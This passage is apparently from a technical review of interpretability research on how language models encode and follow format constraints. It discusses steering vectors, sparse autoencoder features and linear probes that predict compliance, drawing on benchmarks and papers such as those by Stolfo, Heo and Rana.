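Stolfo and colleagues tested format constraints on Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. When the prompt did not mention the constraint, the models met it about 10 percent of the time by accident, for instance by writing a sentence that needed no comma. Adding the instruction vector raised this to about 30 percent, so the vectors carry usable information about which constraint the user wants. When the prompt did state the constraint, the models already complied 60 to 90 percent of the time, and adding the vector improved this noticeably in two of the four models.

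Results varied widely around the average, depending on the constraint. Phi-3 Mini and Gemma 2 2B followed letter-case constraints more often when given only the steering vector than when given only the written instruction. When the constraint was to put a title in double angle brackets, steering helped at almost no layer and sometimes made the model print strings of angle brackets.

Vectors from instruction-tuned Gemma models also steered the untuned versions. In Gemma 2 2B, they steered the untuned model better than vectors computed from that model. The untuned model can evidently act on these directions, so instruction tuning probably did not create the ability to write in JSON or lowercase from nothing. Tuning may have made the request easier to read at the last token.

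*RealControlBench*, published in October 2026, gives a stricter test. It uses 100 of the questions shared by its five constraints to build the vectors and 200 to test them. An answer succeeds only if it meets the constraint, is coherent and adequately answers the question. The table shows the success rate when the researchers steered with the mean difference and left the constraint out of the prompt. The last column gives the range of success rates across the three models without steering, when the prompt stated the constraint.

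| Constraint | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Written in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 85 | 80.5 | 89 | 88.5–97.5 |
| Exactly one sentence | 67 | 28 | 13 | 86–94 |
| No commas | 29 | 20 | 59 | 91–95 |
| Final sentence is a question | 9 | 3.5 | 6 | 89–94 |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91.5–97.5 |

These scores somewhat overstate how well steering works, because the best layer and strength were chosen on the same 200 questions used for scoring. Even so, steering comes close to the written instruction only for lowercase. On Qwen, steering toward a final question did worse than doing nothing, which scored 16 percent. Other ways of finding a direction, such as using the weights of a linear probe, did not change the results much.

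The models follow all five constraints when a user writes them down, so the request must affect the answer. The mean difference at the last prompt token captures enough of the request to produce lowercase text, but too little to produce a fixed ending. One likely reason is that lowercase applies to every token, so adding the same vector throughout the answer can enforce it. "Hope this helps!" belongs only at the end, and a constant vector contains no signal for when the answer should end.

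*RealControlBench* also found that probes could easily detect a request that steering failed to enforce. For the fixed ending, probes on 650 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads were perfectly accurate on 40 validation examples, but shifting the outputs of 48 selected heads produced the ending in none of the 200 answers. The benchmark suggests that the probes may have picked up superficial cues, such as the wording of the instruction.

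### What the vectors contain

The model's last step scores every possible next token, and applying it to an instruction vector shows which tokens the vector promotes. In Phi-3 Mini, Stolfo and colleagues found that the JSON vector promotes an opening bracket followed by a brace, along with "json". The German vector promotes "die", "im" and "dies", and the Urdu vector promotes "Islam" and "Pakistan". The lowercase vector promotes "lower" and "lowest".

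These tokens are specific to each constraint. Some are words that an answer following the constraint would contain, such as "die" and "im" for German. Others are only related to the instruction's subject, such as "lower" for lowercase, or "Pakistan" for an answer in Urdu about water bottles. The vectors seem to combine what the model should do with what the instruction is about.

A list of top tokens also reflects only a small part of a vector. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) split vectors that switch a model from one software tool to another into a part along the output direction for the new tool's first token and a remainder. The first part had only 7 to 17 percent of the vector's length. The paper studied tools, not constraints, but instruction vectors could likewise contain a large shared component that promotes no recognisable word.

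Stolfo and colleagues also compared activations directly. Two prompts on different subjects that both asked for an answer in Urdu had more similar activations than the same prompt with and without the Urdu request. So the language constraint can affect the activation at the end of the prompt more than the subject does. The effect was weaker but still visible when the constraint was to wrap the answer in quotation marks.

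The paper comes closest to comparing constraints in its appendix, which has a two-dimensional map of the individual differences $x_i^+ - x_i$ at layer 20 of Phi-3. The map uses t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The differences for lowercase, JSON, no commas, titles and quotation marks form separate clusters, while those for "answer in all capitals" and "use some words in capitals" lie close together. The paper reports no cosines between the vectors of different constraints.

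Separate clusters are weak evidence against a shared core. Suppose the difference for constraint $c$ is $s + t_c$, a common part plus a specific one. The distance between a lowercase point and a JSON point is then

$$\lVert (s + t_{\text{lower}}) - (s + t_{\text{JSON}}) \rVert = \lVert t_{\text{lower}} - t_{\text{JSON}} \rVert$$

and $s$ has dropped out. Because t-SNE normally works from such distances, the map would look the same with a large core as with none.

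### One vector for many limits, one vector for each word

Building a separate vector for every possible length limit would be impractical, so Stolfo and colleagues built a single conciseness vector from instructions such as "Be concise". They steered Phi-3 with it on 200 prompts that each set a limit of one to five sentences, and compliance rose for all five limits. Increasing the vector's weight shortens the output. One movie plot went from 15 sentences without steering to 3 at weight 20 and 1 at weight 40.

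This is a kind of sharing, since one direction helps with many constraints. But any vector that shortens answers will help with any upper limit, whether or not the model encodes "at most three sentences" along that direction. The t-SNE map of length vectors is more informative because it concerns the requests themselves. The vectors for exact counts of one to five sentences, and for brief and long answers, fell roughly along a line from short to long. This suggests a common length axis on which each limit has its own position, although t-SNE cannot establish that the line is straight in the original space.

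The vectors for different keywords cannot be identical, because each has to encode its own word. They might still share a part that means "include the following word", with the word's identity added to it. Stolfo and colleagues do not separate these two parts.

When the instruction is to end with a given sentence, averaging removes the information about which sentence to use. In IFEval the sentence changes from prompt to prompt, and an average over "Hope you agree with me" and "Is there anything else I can help you with?" does not specify either. Stolfo and colleagues give this as the likely reason the vector fails, but it cannot be the whole reason, because *RealControlBench* used the same sentence every time and still got 0 percent.

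When the prompt did not state the ending, steering did not improve compliance on the validation prompts at any layer in any of the four models. When the prompt did state it, steering helped at some layer in three of them. The averaged vector may carry a general "finish with the required sentence" signal, which is useful only when the prompt supplies the sentence. This is a guess, since there were only eight validation prompts for each constraint, but it could be tested. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the cosine between each example's difference vector and the average vector. A low mean cosine for the varied endings would confirm that the difference vectors point in different directions, and any direction they still shared would be a candidate for the general signal.

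### Requiring a word and forbidding it

For word exclusion, Stolfo and colleagues first used the same method, with instructions such as "ensure the word does not appear in the answer". The resulting vectors often promoted the banned word. The vector for avoiding "fish" had "fish" and "marine" among its top tokens, and the one for avoiding "Europe" had "European". Adding such a vector makes the model more likely to break the rule. But the vector for avoiding "adult" promoted "youth" and "Children", and the one for avoiding "hypothesis" promoted "instead", which seems more consistent with obeying the instruction.

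Computing the vector for *including* the word and subtracting it fixed the problem, and this worked better on validation prompts than adding the exclusion vector. In one example, the prompt asked for the steps for a task in the business software SAP and banned the word "step". Phi-3 wrote "By following these steps", but with the inclusion vector subtracted, it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide".

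So a single axis seems to control both constraints, with a push one way for "include fish" and the other way for "avoid fish". The two requests do not sit at opposite ends of that axis, however. If the exclusion vector were the negative of the inclusion vector, adding it would suppress the word. A better description is that both vectors contain a component for the word at issue, with the same sign, plus something that distinguishes requiring from forbidding:

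$$v_{\text{include}} \approx d_w + r, \qquad v_{\text{exclude}} \approx d_w + f$$

Here $d_w$ stands for the word, and $r$ and $f$ stand for "require" and "forbid". To obey a ban, the model has to use $f$ to reverse the effect of $d_w$. This decomposition is a hypothesis, because Stolfo and colleagues did not report the angle between the inclusion and exclusion vectors for the same word.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studies when the reversal fails. The experiments use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". The model gets each prompt with and without an instruction not to use that word. Despite the instruction, the word appeared in 5 percent of sampled answers when its probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44 percent when that probability was 0.8 or higher.

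Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer under the ban contained the banned word, which happened for 624 prompts. The ban raised the word's probability in 27 percent of failures and 13 percent of successes. Mentioning the word can therefore make it more likely, but this explains only a minority of failures. In another 40 percent, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but the most likely answer still contained it. Attention patterns did not distinguish failures from successes, since the model attended more to the banned word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes.

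To find where the ban takes effect, Rana used activation patching, which means replacing an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measuring how the output changes. The patch replaced the residual stream at the last prompt token, in the run with the ban, with its value from the run without the ban. Up to layer 17 this had almost no effect. From layer 20 onward it worked in opposite directions for the two outcomes:

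- In successes, removing the ban's effect made the banned word more likely, by up to 0.07 through layer 25 and by 0.24 at layer 26.
- In failures, removing it made the banned word *less* likely, by up to 0.15 at layer 24.

Rana reports a larger change of 0.38 for successes at the final layer, but a replacement there reproduces the run without the ban, so it doesn't help locate the effect. Part of the difference between successes and failures also follows from the definition of failure, which requires the banned word to be likely. The patching does show that the ban's effect at the last token appears in late layers, and that in failures it makes the banned word more likely on average.

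This may explain the exclusion vectors. Stolfo and colleagues computed them from base requests that often had nothing to do with the banned word. A model asked about water bottles would not have said "Europe" anyway, so there was nothing to suppress, and the average would mostly reflect the mention of Europe. If so, vectors computed from prompts where the word is likely but the model avoids it should have a negative component along $d_w$. Nobody has located the heads that perform the reversal. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), which measures the same rebound in models told not to mention something, leaves the responsible circuits to future work.

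### Splitting a request into features

An instruction vector is a single direction, and it may be the sum of several more meaningful ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find them. It rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, which researchers call features. For an activation $z$ with $d$ numbers,

$$a = \sigma(zW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat z = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

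The vector $a$ has $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching number in $a$ gives its strength. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat z$ close to $z$ while keeping $a$ sparse. In the study below, the dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has about 65,000 features for activations of 2,304 numbers.

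He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, looked for features that respond to each of five instructions: include a keyword, summarise, and translate into French, Chinese or English. Translation and summary are closer to base requests than to constraints. They wrote each instruction in six ways, including versions in Chinese, German and Japanese, because vectors from a single phrasing tended to capture that phrasing. For each feature, they counted how often it was off without the instruction and on with it. They then steered the model with the 15 highest-scoring features, adding each feature's direction at its average strength.

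No single feature was enough to make the model obey the instruction. The top-ranked feature for French translation gave zero accuracy, and so did a feature that responded to words like "translated" and the names of languages. Using fewer than five features had almost no effect, 15 gave the best results, and performance fell as the number approached 30. With 15 features, the model fully obeyed about a quarter of the time. He and colleagues also report a loose score of about 0.7, but it counts answers that only mention the instruction. One answer that passed began "French Translation: Please translate the translation into French." They tuned the number of features on French translation alone.

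Other constraints may need fewer features, and whether one is enough depends on the constraint. *RealControlBench* steered Gemma 2 9B with one feature at a time and reached 84.5 percent on writing in lowercase, between 2.5 and 5 percent on writing one sentence, avoiding commas and ending with a question, and 0 percent on the fixed ending.

He and colleagues did not compare the feature sets of different instructions, and their correlation maps cover pairs of features within one task, so SAIF does not show whether the sets overlap. Some overlap between the translation tasks seems likely, because several of the 15 French features respond to words such as "sentence" and "convert", which appear in the instructions for all three languages. That overlap would reflect the wording of the requests and would not mean that the model translates into each language in the same way.

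The results by layer give a better hint that constraints share features. At the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, a highly ranked feature promotes only words such as "French" and "Paris". Three layers earlier, the closest matching feature promotes the names of English, Spanish, French and Hindi. Language constraints may therefore share features in the middle of the model and separate near the output. However, the earlier features did not steer the model. The loose score was 0.64 with features from the last layer and 0.33 with features from the one before, and steering with features from layers further back produced repetitive text.

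*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes the kind of comparison that SAIF lacks, but for tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. It selected features for four such tasks and, for each pair, divided the number of features shared by both tasks by the number selected for either. The largest value for one type of autoencoder was 0.40. None of the features appeared in the set for an unrelated task about cities and countries. The same count for lowercase, word limits and banned words would show whether any feature responds to all of them.

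### Why separate vectors do not show separate subspaces

All of these studies build a separate vector or feature set for each constraint, which would differ between constraints even if most of each were shared. The lowercase vector could be $s + t_{\text{lower}}$, where $s$ is a large component shared across constraints and $t_{\text{lower}}$ is specific to lowercase, and steering with it would still produce lowercase. The specific top tokens, the separate clusters and the need for a new vector for each keyword all come from the constraint-specific component $t_c$, so none of them is evidence about $s$.

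The simplest remedy is to compute the cosine between instruction vectors at the same layer, using the same base requests. If $s$ and the specific parts are at right angles and all the $t_c$ have the same length, the cosine between two vectors is

$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert t\rVert^2}$$

which is the share of the squared length that the constraints have in common. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) has useful reference points for reading such a number. It treats a cosine as above chance if it exceeds $2/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.042 for Gemma 2 2B. It also computes each vector twice from random halves of the data. Those two versions usually had a cosine of at least 0.91, which is about the most one could expect from two constraints that share everything.

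*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared the vectors for three decisions, which were to run code, to search and to ask the user a question. Across five models, the cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.324 to 0.643. The paper also measured the overlap between the sets of dimensions with the largest 10 percent of values in each vector. The overlap was 0.108 to 0.228 for pairs and 0.042 to 0.068 for all three, and the paper concluded that the vectors have little in common. However, random sets of that size would overlap by only about 0.053 for pairs and 0.004 for all three, so the three-way overlap is more than ten times chance. Together with the cosines, this suggests that the vectors have a substantial common part. If constraints behave like tools, it is quite possible that they have one too.

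A high cosine could also arise just because every prompt with a constraint contains an extra sentence. *HyperSteer* (2025), which uses a network to generate steering vectors, found that similarities between vectors for different concepts came partly from shared prompt templates. A fair comparison would add a sentence of similar length, such as "I bought it last week", to the plain prompts before subtracting.

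A component shared across constraints might also have no effect on the model's output, so the comparison should end with steering. The closest test so far is in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), which steered three models on IFEval along a direction meant to strengthen compliance with the prompt in general. Overall accuracy fell from 0.303 to 0.152 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.209 to 0.092 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and rose slightly in Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.285 to 0.304 at the highest strength. That direction does not control compliance with constraints in general, but it came from research on values, and a direction built from constraints might do better.

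A researcher could estimate the shared direction $s$ by averaging the instruction vectors for lowercase, JSON, word limits and a dozen other constraints, since the parts specific to each constraint would largely cancel. They could then add this average to the model's activations on prompts that state a constraint left out of it, such as a ban on commas. If the model followed the ban more often, the shared part would be helping with a constraint outside the average. Subtracting the average from the lowercase vector and steering with the remainder would show how much of that vector's effect depends on the shared part.

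## Whether activations before the answer predict that a constraint will be met

In a paper presented at ICLR 2025, Heo and colleagues looked for activations, as early as the last prompt token, that predict whether a model will meet a constraint. Their main result suggests that constraints do not all share one subspace, although readers often take the paper as evidence that they do.

### Five constraints on the same hundred requests

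The IFEval-simple dataset has 500 prompts and five constraints: include a keyword, avoid a keyword, use a keyword a set number of times, leave placeholders in square brackets, and end with a given sentence. Four chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini) answered the prompts using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Each model therefore gives one answer per prompt, which IFEval's programs can mark as a success or a failure.

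Heo and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether an answer met its constraint, using activations at the last prompt token, the middle of the answer and its end. The model has written nothing at the last prompt token, so a probe that beats guessing there predicts the result before the answer begins.

Heo and colleagues' probes at the last prompt token had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88, depending on the model, when the test prompts had new base requests but the same five constraint types. Scores were lower in the middle of the answer and recovered toward the end. When they trained on four types and tested on the fifth, the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.56, about the same as guessing. Five types might be too few for a probe to pick out what they have in common, so Heo and colleagues also tried IFEval's full set of 25, but scores on new types were still close to chance. Rocchetti and Ferrara, however,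 found no signal before the answer.

### Why the "instruction-following dimension" suggests a shared subspace

Heo and colleagues call the probe's direction the "instruction-following dimension", which suggests one axis for every instruction. The poster for Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues' *Do LLMs know internally when they follow or do not follow instructions?* (2025) encourages this reading by reprinting a passage from the submitted draft. According to the passage, the dimension generalises to unseen tasks and therefore captures "a fundamental aspect of instruction adherence". Readers who take "task" to mean a constraint, not the base request, will think the dimension generalises to new constraint types, which the test on those types contradicts. A workshop abstract of the same work, *Do LLMs internally "know" when they follow instructions?*, also introduces a single dimension linked to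 successful instruction following.

The poster's own heading gives both results, and its discussion suggests that different categories of instruction may have their own geometries.

The two scores together limit how much the types could share. Take the model from the worked example, where $m_c = s + u_c$, and let $a$ be the squared length of the shared part $s$ and $b$ the squared length of each specific part $u_c$. The AUROC of a probe trained on all five types, and that of a probe trained on four and tested on the fifth, are

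$$\text{pooled} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{a + \tfrac{b}{5}}\right), \qquad \text{held out} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\;a}{\sqrt{a + \tfrac{b}{4}}}\right)$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ appears because an AUROC compares two noisy answers with each other, not one answer with a fixed cutoff. Within the reported ranges, a pooled score of 0.74 and a held-out score of 0.56 are the pair most favourable to sharing. These give $a = 0.053$ and $b = 0.77$, so the shared part has about 6 percent of the signal's squared length and, on these assumptions, the constraint types are almost separate.

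### Forbidden keywords and a possible reversed axis

Held-out probes scored below 0.5 on forbidden keywords. A plausible reason for a reversal is that a probe trained on prompts that require a keyword might learn how naturally the word fits the base request. A good fit makes the word easier to include and, as Rana's experiments with banned words showed, harder to avoid. The two constraints would then share a direction with opposite signs, as in the earlier example of requiring and forbidding "dog".

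Only scores well below 0.5 would support a reversed axis. If the axis reversed completely, the score would be the mirror image of 0.74 to 0.88, or 0.12 to 0.26. Each type has only 100 prompts. With 50 successes and 50 failures, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of 0.058, so anything from about 0.39 to 0.61 is ordinary noise, and a score in the 0.4s is no evidence of reversal. Even a real reversal would be diluted here, because the training data also include placeholders and fixed endings, where the fit of a keyword is irrelevant. Training a probe on required keywords alone and testing it on forbidden ones would be a sharper test.

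### Recognising the type instead of forecasting success

A probe could reach an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 by recognising the type of constraint, without any information about the particular answer. The activation at the last prompt token encodes which constraint the user asked for, and all five types appear in both the training and the test data. If a model obeys some types much more often than others, a probe could score each prompt by its type's usual success rate. This would work quite well when the AUROC ranks prompts of all types together, but it would fail on a new type, as Heo and colleagues' probes did.

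How well the constraint type alone would predict success depends on how much success rates differ between types. Mistral-7B succeeded on 58 percent of the prompts overall. If its rates for the five types were 90, 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent, the type alone would give an AUROC of 0.80. If they were 70, 65, 60, 50 and 45 percent, it would give 0.61. Phi-3 Mini succeeded on 71 percent of the prompts overall and met the keyword-frequency constraint every time. Its rates for the other four types are not known. If they were identical, the type alone would give 0.64, and any differences among them would raise that figure. Type recognition could therefore account for a good part of the reported scores, though not necessarily all. Computing the AUROC within each type and then averaging would remove its effect.

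A probe that mostly recognises constraint types has little satisfaction signal to carry over to a new type, so a low held-out score is weaker evidence against sharing. If the AUROC within a type were actually 0.60, a held-out score of 0.56 would be compatible with a shared part that makes up about a quarter of the signal's squared length, up from 6 percent.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such surface information predicts the outcome in a related setting, where the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions, contradicts the user's message. The benchmark has 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as JSON against plain prose, and a program decides which side the answer followed. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only about 10 percent of conflicts.

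A classifier trained only on the constraint pair, the style in which each side phrased its demand, and which side had which constraint reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes. The best probe on Llama's activations at the last prompt token reached 0.97, and shuffling the labels brought probes down to chance. So the activations contain information about the outcome beyond the type of constraint.

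The 17-point gap may overstate how well activations before the answer predict whether a constraint will be met. The classifier adds separate contributions from the pair of constraints and from which side had which constraint, so it cannot represent a model's preference for plain prose over JSON, whichever side asks for it. Activations could encode that preference without predicting anything about a particular answer.

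Balp-Straffon and colleagues also grouped the constraints into categories and tested probes across them, on two other models. The results resemble those for new types in IFEval-simple:

| Model | Pooled probe, at its best layer and token | Within a category, average | Across categories, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.951 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.930 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The drop from the first column to the second suggests that much of the pooled accuracy came from differences between categories, although probes for a single category also have less training data, which could lower their accuracy. The pooled scores come from the last token of the answer for Qwen and the first for gpt-oss-20b, so unlike Llama's 0.97, they are not predictions made before the answer.

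### Pushing along the dimension

Heo and colleagues also tested whether their direction affects the model's behaviour. They trained a probe on all of IFEval-simple and added a multiple of its weights $D$ to the last layer's activation at the last prompt token, $R' = R + \alpha D$. They did this for every prompt, including those the model already handled correctly. The table shows the share of answers that met the constraint.

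| Model | No change | Random direction | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Moving activations along the probe direction raised success by 2 to 6 percentage points, which for Llama-2-7B is about ten answers out of 500. GPT-4's quality scores stayed the same or rose slightly. The advantage over random directions looks larger, mainly because moving activations in random directions made the models worse. Heo and colleagues also trained the probe on the test prompts, though they report similar, slightly worse results when they held out 30 percent of them.

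An edit to the last layer's output at the final prompt token can affect only the model's choice of its first word, because later tokens attend to the activations that enter each layer. If the edit was confined to that token, as the description implies, every gain came from changing the first word. That change can still matter, for example when it leads the model to begin the requested text directly.

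To find out what the direction represents, Heo and colleagues rewrote 20 forbidden-keyword prompts in three ways, changing the familiarity of the task, the difficulty of the instruction or only the phrasing. For each kind of change, they made five new versions, averaged their activations, and measured the cosine between the shift in activations and the probe's direction in the two Llama models. The shift from rephrasing aligned most closely with the probe's direction. They suggest that this explains why rewording a prompt can improve compliance even when its content hardly changes.

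The result could also explain the poor transfer. Each constraint type has its own wording, so a direction that tracks which phrasings of a keyword ban work well would have little to do with phrasings of a request for placeholders. But the analysis covers only one type, and the direction may track something else for the other four.

### One direction or four for conflicting instructions

Balp-Straffon and colleagues got much larger effects from steering, and they compared a single direction for all constraints with one for each. They steered Llama-3.1-8B toward following the system prompt in four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They tested each conflict both ways, with either constraint in the system prompt. They counted only coherent answers, because one setting with an apparent compliance rate of 27.6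 percent produced repetition loops 98.3 percent of the time.

The layer 12 experiments tested a logistic regression probe trained on all the conflicts together, a separate probe for each of the four conflicts, the equal-weight mean of those four probes, and a "mass-mean" direction. The mass-mean direction is the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes, corrected for how activations vary within each outcome.

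| Direction added | Share of coherent answers that follow the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Probe for one conflict, strength 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Mean of the four probes, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Mean of the four probes, strength 7 | 0.530 |
| Mass-mean direction | 0.156 |

The mass-mean direction separated the two outcomes best, but it hardly steered the model and introduced refusals and repetition. The probe trained on all the conflicts together also steered worse than the mean, although the two directions had a high cosine similarity. The paper's explanation is that the conflicts with the largest differences in activations dominate the pooled probe's weights.

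Steering along the mean may have worked because the four directions share a core $s$, which averaging keeps while largely cancelling the specific parts. But it could also have worked if the directions had nothing in common. The average of four orthogonal unit vectors, rescaled to length 1, has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, so a push of strength 7 along the mean is a push of 3.5 along all four directions at once. A single probe pushes along only one, and the score covers all four conflicts. The paper used the same four conflicts to build the mean and to test it. Averaging three of the probes and steering the fourth conflict would separate the two explanations, because only a shared part could help there.

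Steering worked in both directions for lists and openings, which fits a general push toward the system prompt, but in only one direction for JSON and tense. The model switched to plain text (0.85) and present tense (0.95) when the system prompt asked for them, but compliance stayed at its floor when the system prompt asked for JSON or past tense. On these two conflicts, the vector may just push toward plain text and away from past tense. The tense score is somewhat inflated because the checking program counted some future-tense answers as present tense.

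The paper used difference of means, the mass-mean method and logistic regression to find three directions for the same outcome on the same data. In Llama, the difference-of-means and mass-mean directions had an average absolute cosine of 0.022, compared with about 0.012 for two random directions. If two methods can find nearly orthogonal directions for the same property, then nearly orthogonal probes for lowercase and word limits don't show that the model represents the two constraints separately. A comparison needs to at least use the same method for both constraints.

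### Forecasts of length and format

Some constraints concern properties of an answer that a model's activations predict even when the user sets no constraint. Length is the best-studied example. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict the number of tokens in the answer from activations at the last prompt token. On ordinary datasets of questions and problems, the probes' error was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the median length. On prompts that asked the model to count down from a given number, which fixes the answer's length, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was off by about 5 tokens, compared with 150 for the median guess.

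Part of the forecast can be made from the prompt's text alone. On a set of school mathematics problems, a simple model that used only the prompt's words and length achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the median. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) also predicted answer length from a model's activations, and concluded that they contain enough information to do so.

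Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, found that small nonlinear probes on the prompt's activations could also predict the length of an answer, the number of reasoning steps, which animal a story would introduce and which option the model would choose after explaining itself. The models' own estimates of their answer length were much worse than the probes' predictions. For story animals and for whether an answer would be correct, the probes' accuracy was high at the start of the answer, lower in the middle and higher again near the end, as Heo and colleagues found for constraints.

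Format constraints are closer to those in IFEval. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions in exactly three bullet points, or in JSON with specified fields. They trained linear probes on activations at the final prompt token to predict whether the answer would keep to the format, and let the probes abstain below a confidence threshold set on separate data. JSON errors were harder to predict than bullet-point errors. On two of three question sets, the JSON probe made predictions for at least 8 percent of prompts, and at least 84 percent of those predictions were correct. On the third, it abstained every time. An operator could use the JSON probe to catch a few failures early, but would still have to check most answers.

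To predict whether an answer will meet a length limit, a probe has to combine a forecast of the answer's length with the limit in the prompt, since an 80-word answer meets a limit of 100 words but breaks a limit of 50. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to meet length targets between 10 and 4,000 words, then probed the first generated token for the length of the finished answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe found almost no signal in the early layers, and its accuracy rose sharply around layer 10. The length training strengthened the signal. If the probed prompts stated a target, as the training prompts did, the probe may have been detecting the requested length, which matches the finished length when a well-trained model follows the request.

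Answers that fail an IFEval constraint tend to be longer than answers that meet it, so probes in studies of constraints could have gained some accuracy on IFEval from expected length alone. A companion paper with more controlled tests, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), found that internal states improved estimates of whether a model had followed an instruction but were still inadequate in more complex cases.

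It is unclear whether the model uses these forecasts. Merzouk and colleagues added their probe's direction to layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, which changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the sign and strength of the addition. They did not test a random direction for comparison, and they note that the result does not show that the model uses the estimate when it is not steered. The probes also transferred unevenly to other datasets. Probes of the remaining length trained on ordinary text beat the median guess on 29 of 44 tests, while probes trained on counting prompts did so on 2 of 28.

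Model size may matter more than any of this. A rhyme is a constraint on the end of a line, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) probed for it at the line break before the second line of a couplet. The probes did better there than at later positions only in the largest Qwen3 model and the largest Llama-3 model. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero. Dong and colleagues similarly found that larger models within a family gave more accurate forecasts. The largest model that Heo and colleagues probed has 13 billion parameters, so larger models could still have a general signal that a constraint will be met.

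## Whether activations over the answer show that a constraint is met

Once a model has written part of an answer, the activations at the answer's tokens could show whether the text so far meets the constraint. In the broadest study of these activations, a preprint of April 2026, Rocchetti and Ferrara examined nine constraints in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. They conclude that the models have no universal mechanism for meeting constraints, and that the models monitor constraints while writing and do not plan for them beforehand. The second conclusion seems to contradict the early signal that Heo and colleagues found at the last prompt token.

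### Answers that the probed models did not write

Rocchetti and Ferrara classify their nine constraints, which they call tasks, as structural, lexical, semantic or stylistic. The first three rows of the table are structural tasks and the fourth is a lexical one. Each task has several options, and a prompt asks for one of them.

| Task | Options | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Character count | 30, 50, 100, 140, 200 or 280 characters | Language models and web text |
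| Word count | 2 to 21 words | Language models and web text |
| JSON format | An object about one of ten subjects, such as an animal or a vehicle | Language models |
| Term inclusion and term exclusion | 16 words, from "smoker" to "the" | Language models and web text |
| Topic | World, sports, business or technology | News articles |
| Sentiment | Positive or negative | Film and product reviews |
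| Register | Formal or informal | A text-editing dataset |
| Toxicity | Toxic or non-toxic | Online comments |

The researchers collected all the answers in advance. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen1.5 7B and Mistral 7B wrote some of them, and the rest came from existing text. A short program or the dataset's own label determined which option each answer fitted. The researchers then ran each of the three models they studied once over the prompt and the finished answer and saved the activations. So none of the three was generating text while its activations were recorded, and one of them, Qwen2.5 0.5B, had written none of the answers.

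To make a failure, they usually took a correct answer to a different option of the same task, and they kept successes and failures equally common. For sentiment, there are four combinations:

- The prompt asks for a positive review and the text is positive (success).
- The prompt asks for a negative review and the text is negative (success).
- The prompt asks for a positive review and the text is negative (failure).
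- The prompt asks for a negative review and the text is positive (failure).

This design has a real strength. If the combinations are equally common, neither the prompt nor the text reveals the label, because each prompt and each text appears in as many successes as failures. A linear probe can't work out the match by itself either. Suppose the activations held only two separate signals, $p$ for the requested sentiment and $t$ for the sentiment of the text, each 1 for positive and 0 for negative. A linear probe's score would be $s(p,t) = \alpha p + \beta t + \gamma$, and then

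$$s(1,1) + s(0,0) = s(1,0) + s(0,1)$$

The scores of the two successes would add up to the same total as the scores of the two failures, so no cutoff could separate the successes from the failures. If a linear probe succeeds, the model must already have combined the request and the text into something like a signal of whether they match. This argument doesn't cover nonlinear probes, which can combine the two themselves.

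Swapping answers between prompts works badly for some tasks. In the JSON task, a correct JSON object about a vehicle counts as a failure when it is paired with the prompt that asks for one about an animal. The correct and swapped answers are both valid JSON, so a probe trained on such pairs would learn to check the subject and ignore the format. In term exclusion, swapping rarely produces a failure, because a sentence that avoids "smoker" will usually avoid "recipe" as well. The failures must instead be texts that happen to contain the banned word.

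### General probes against specialists

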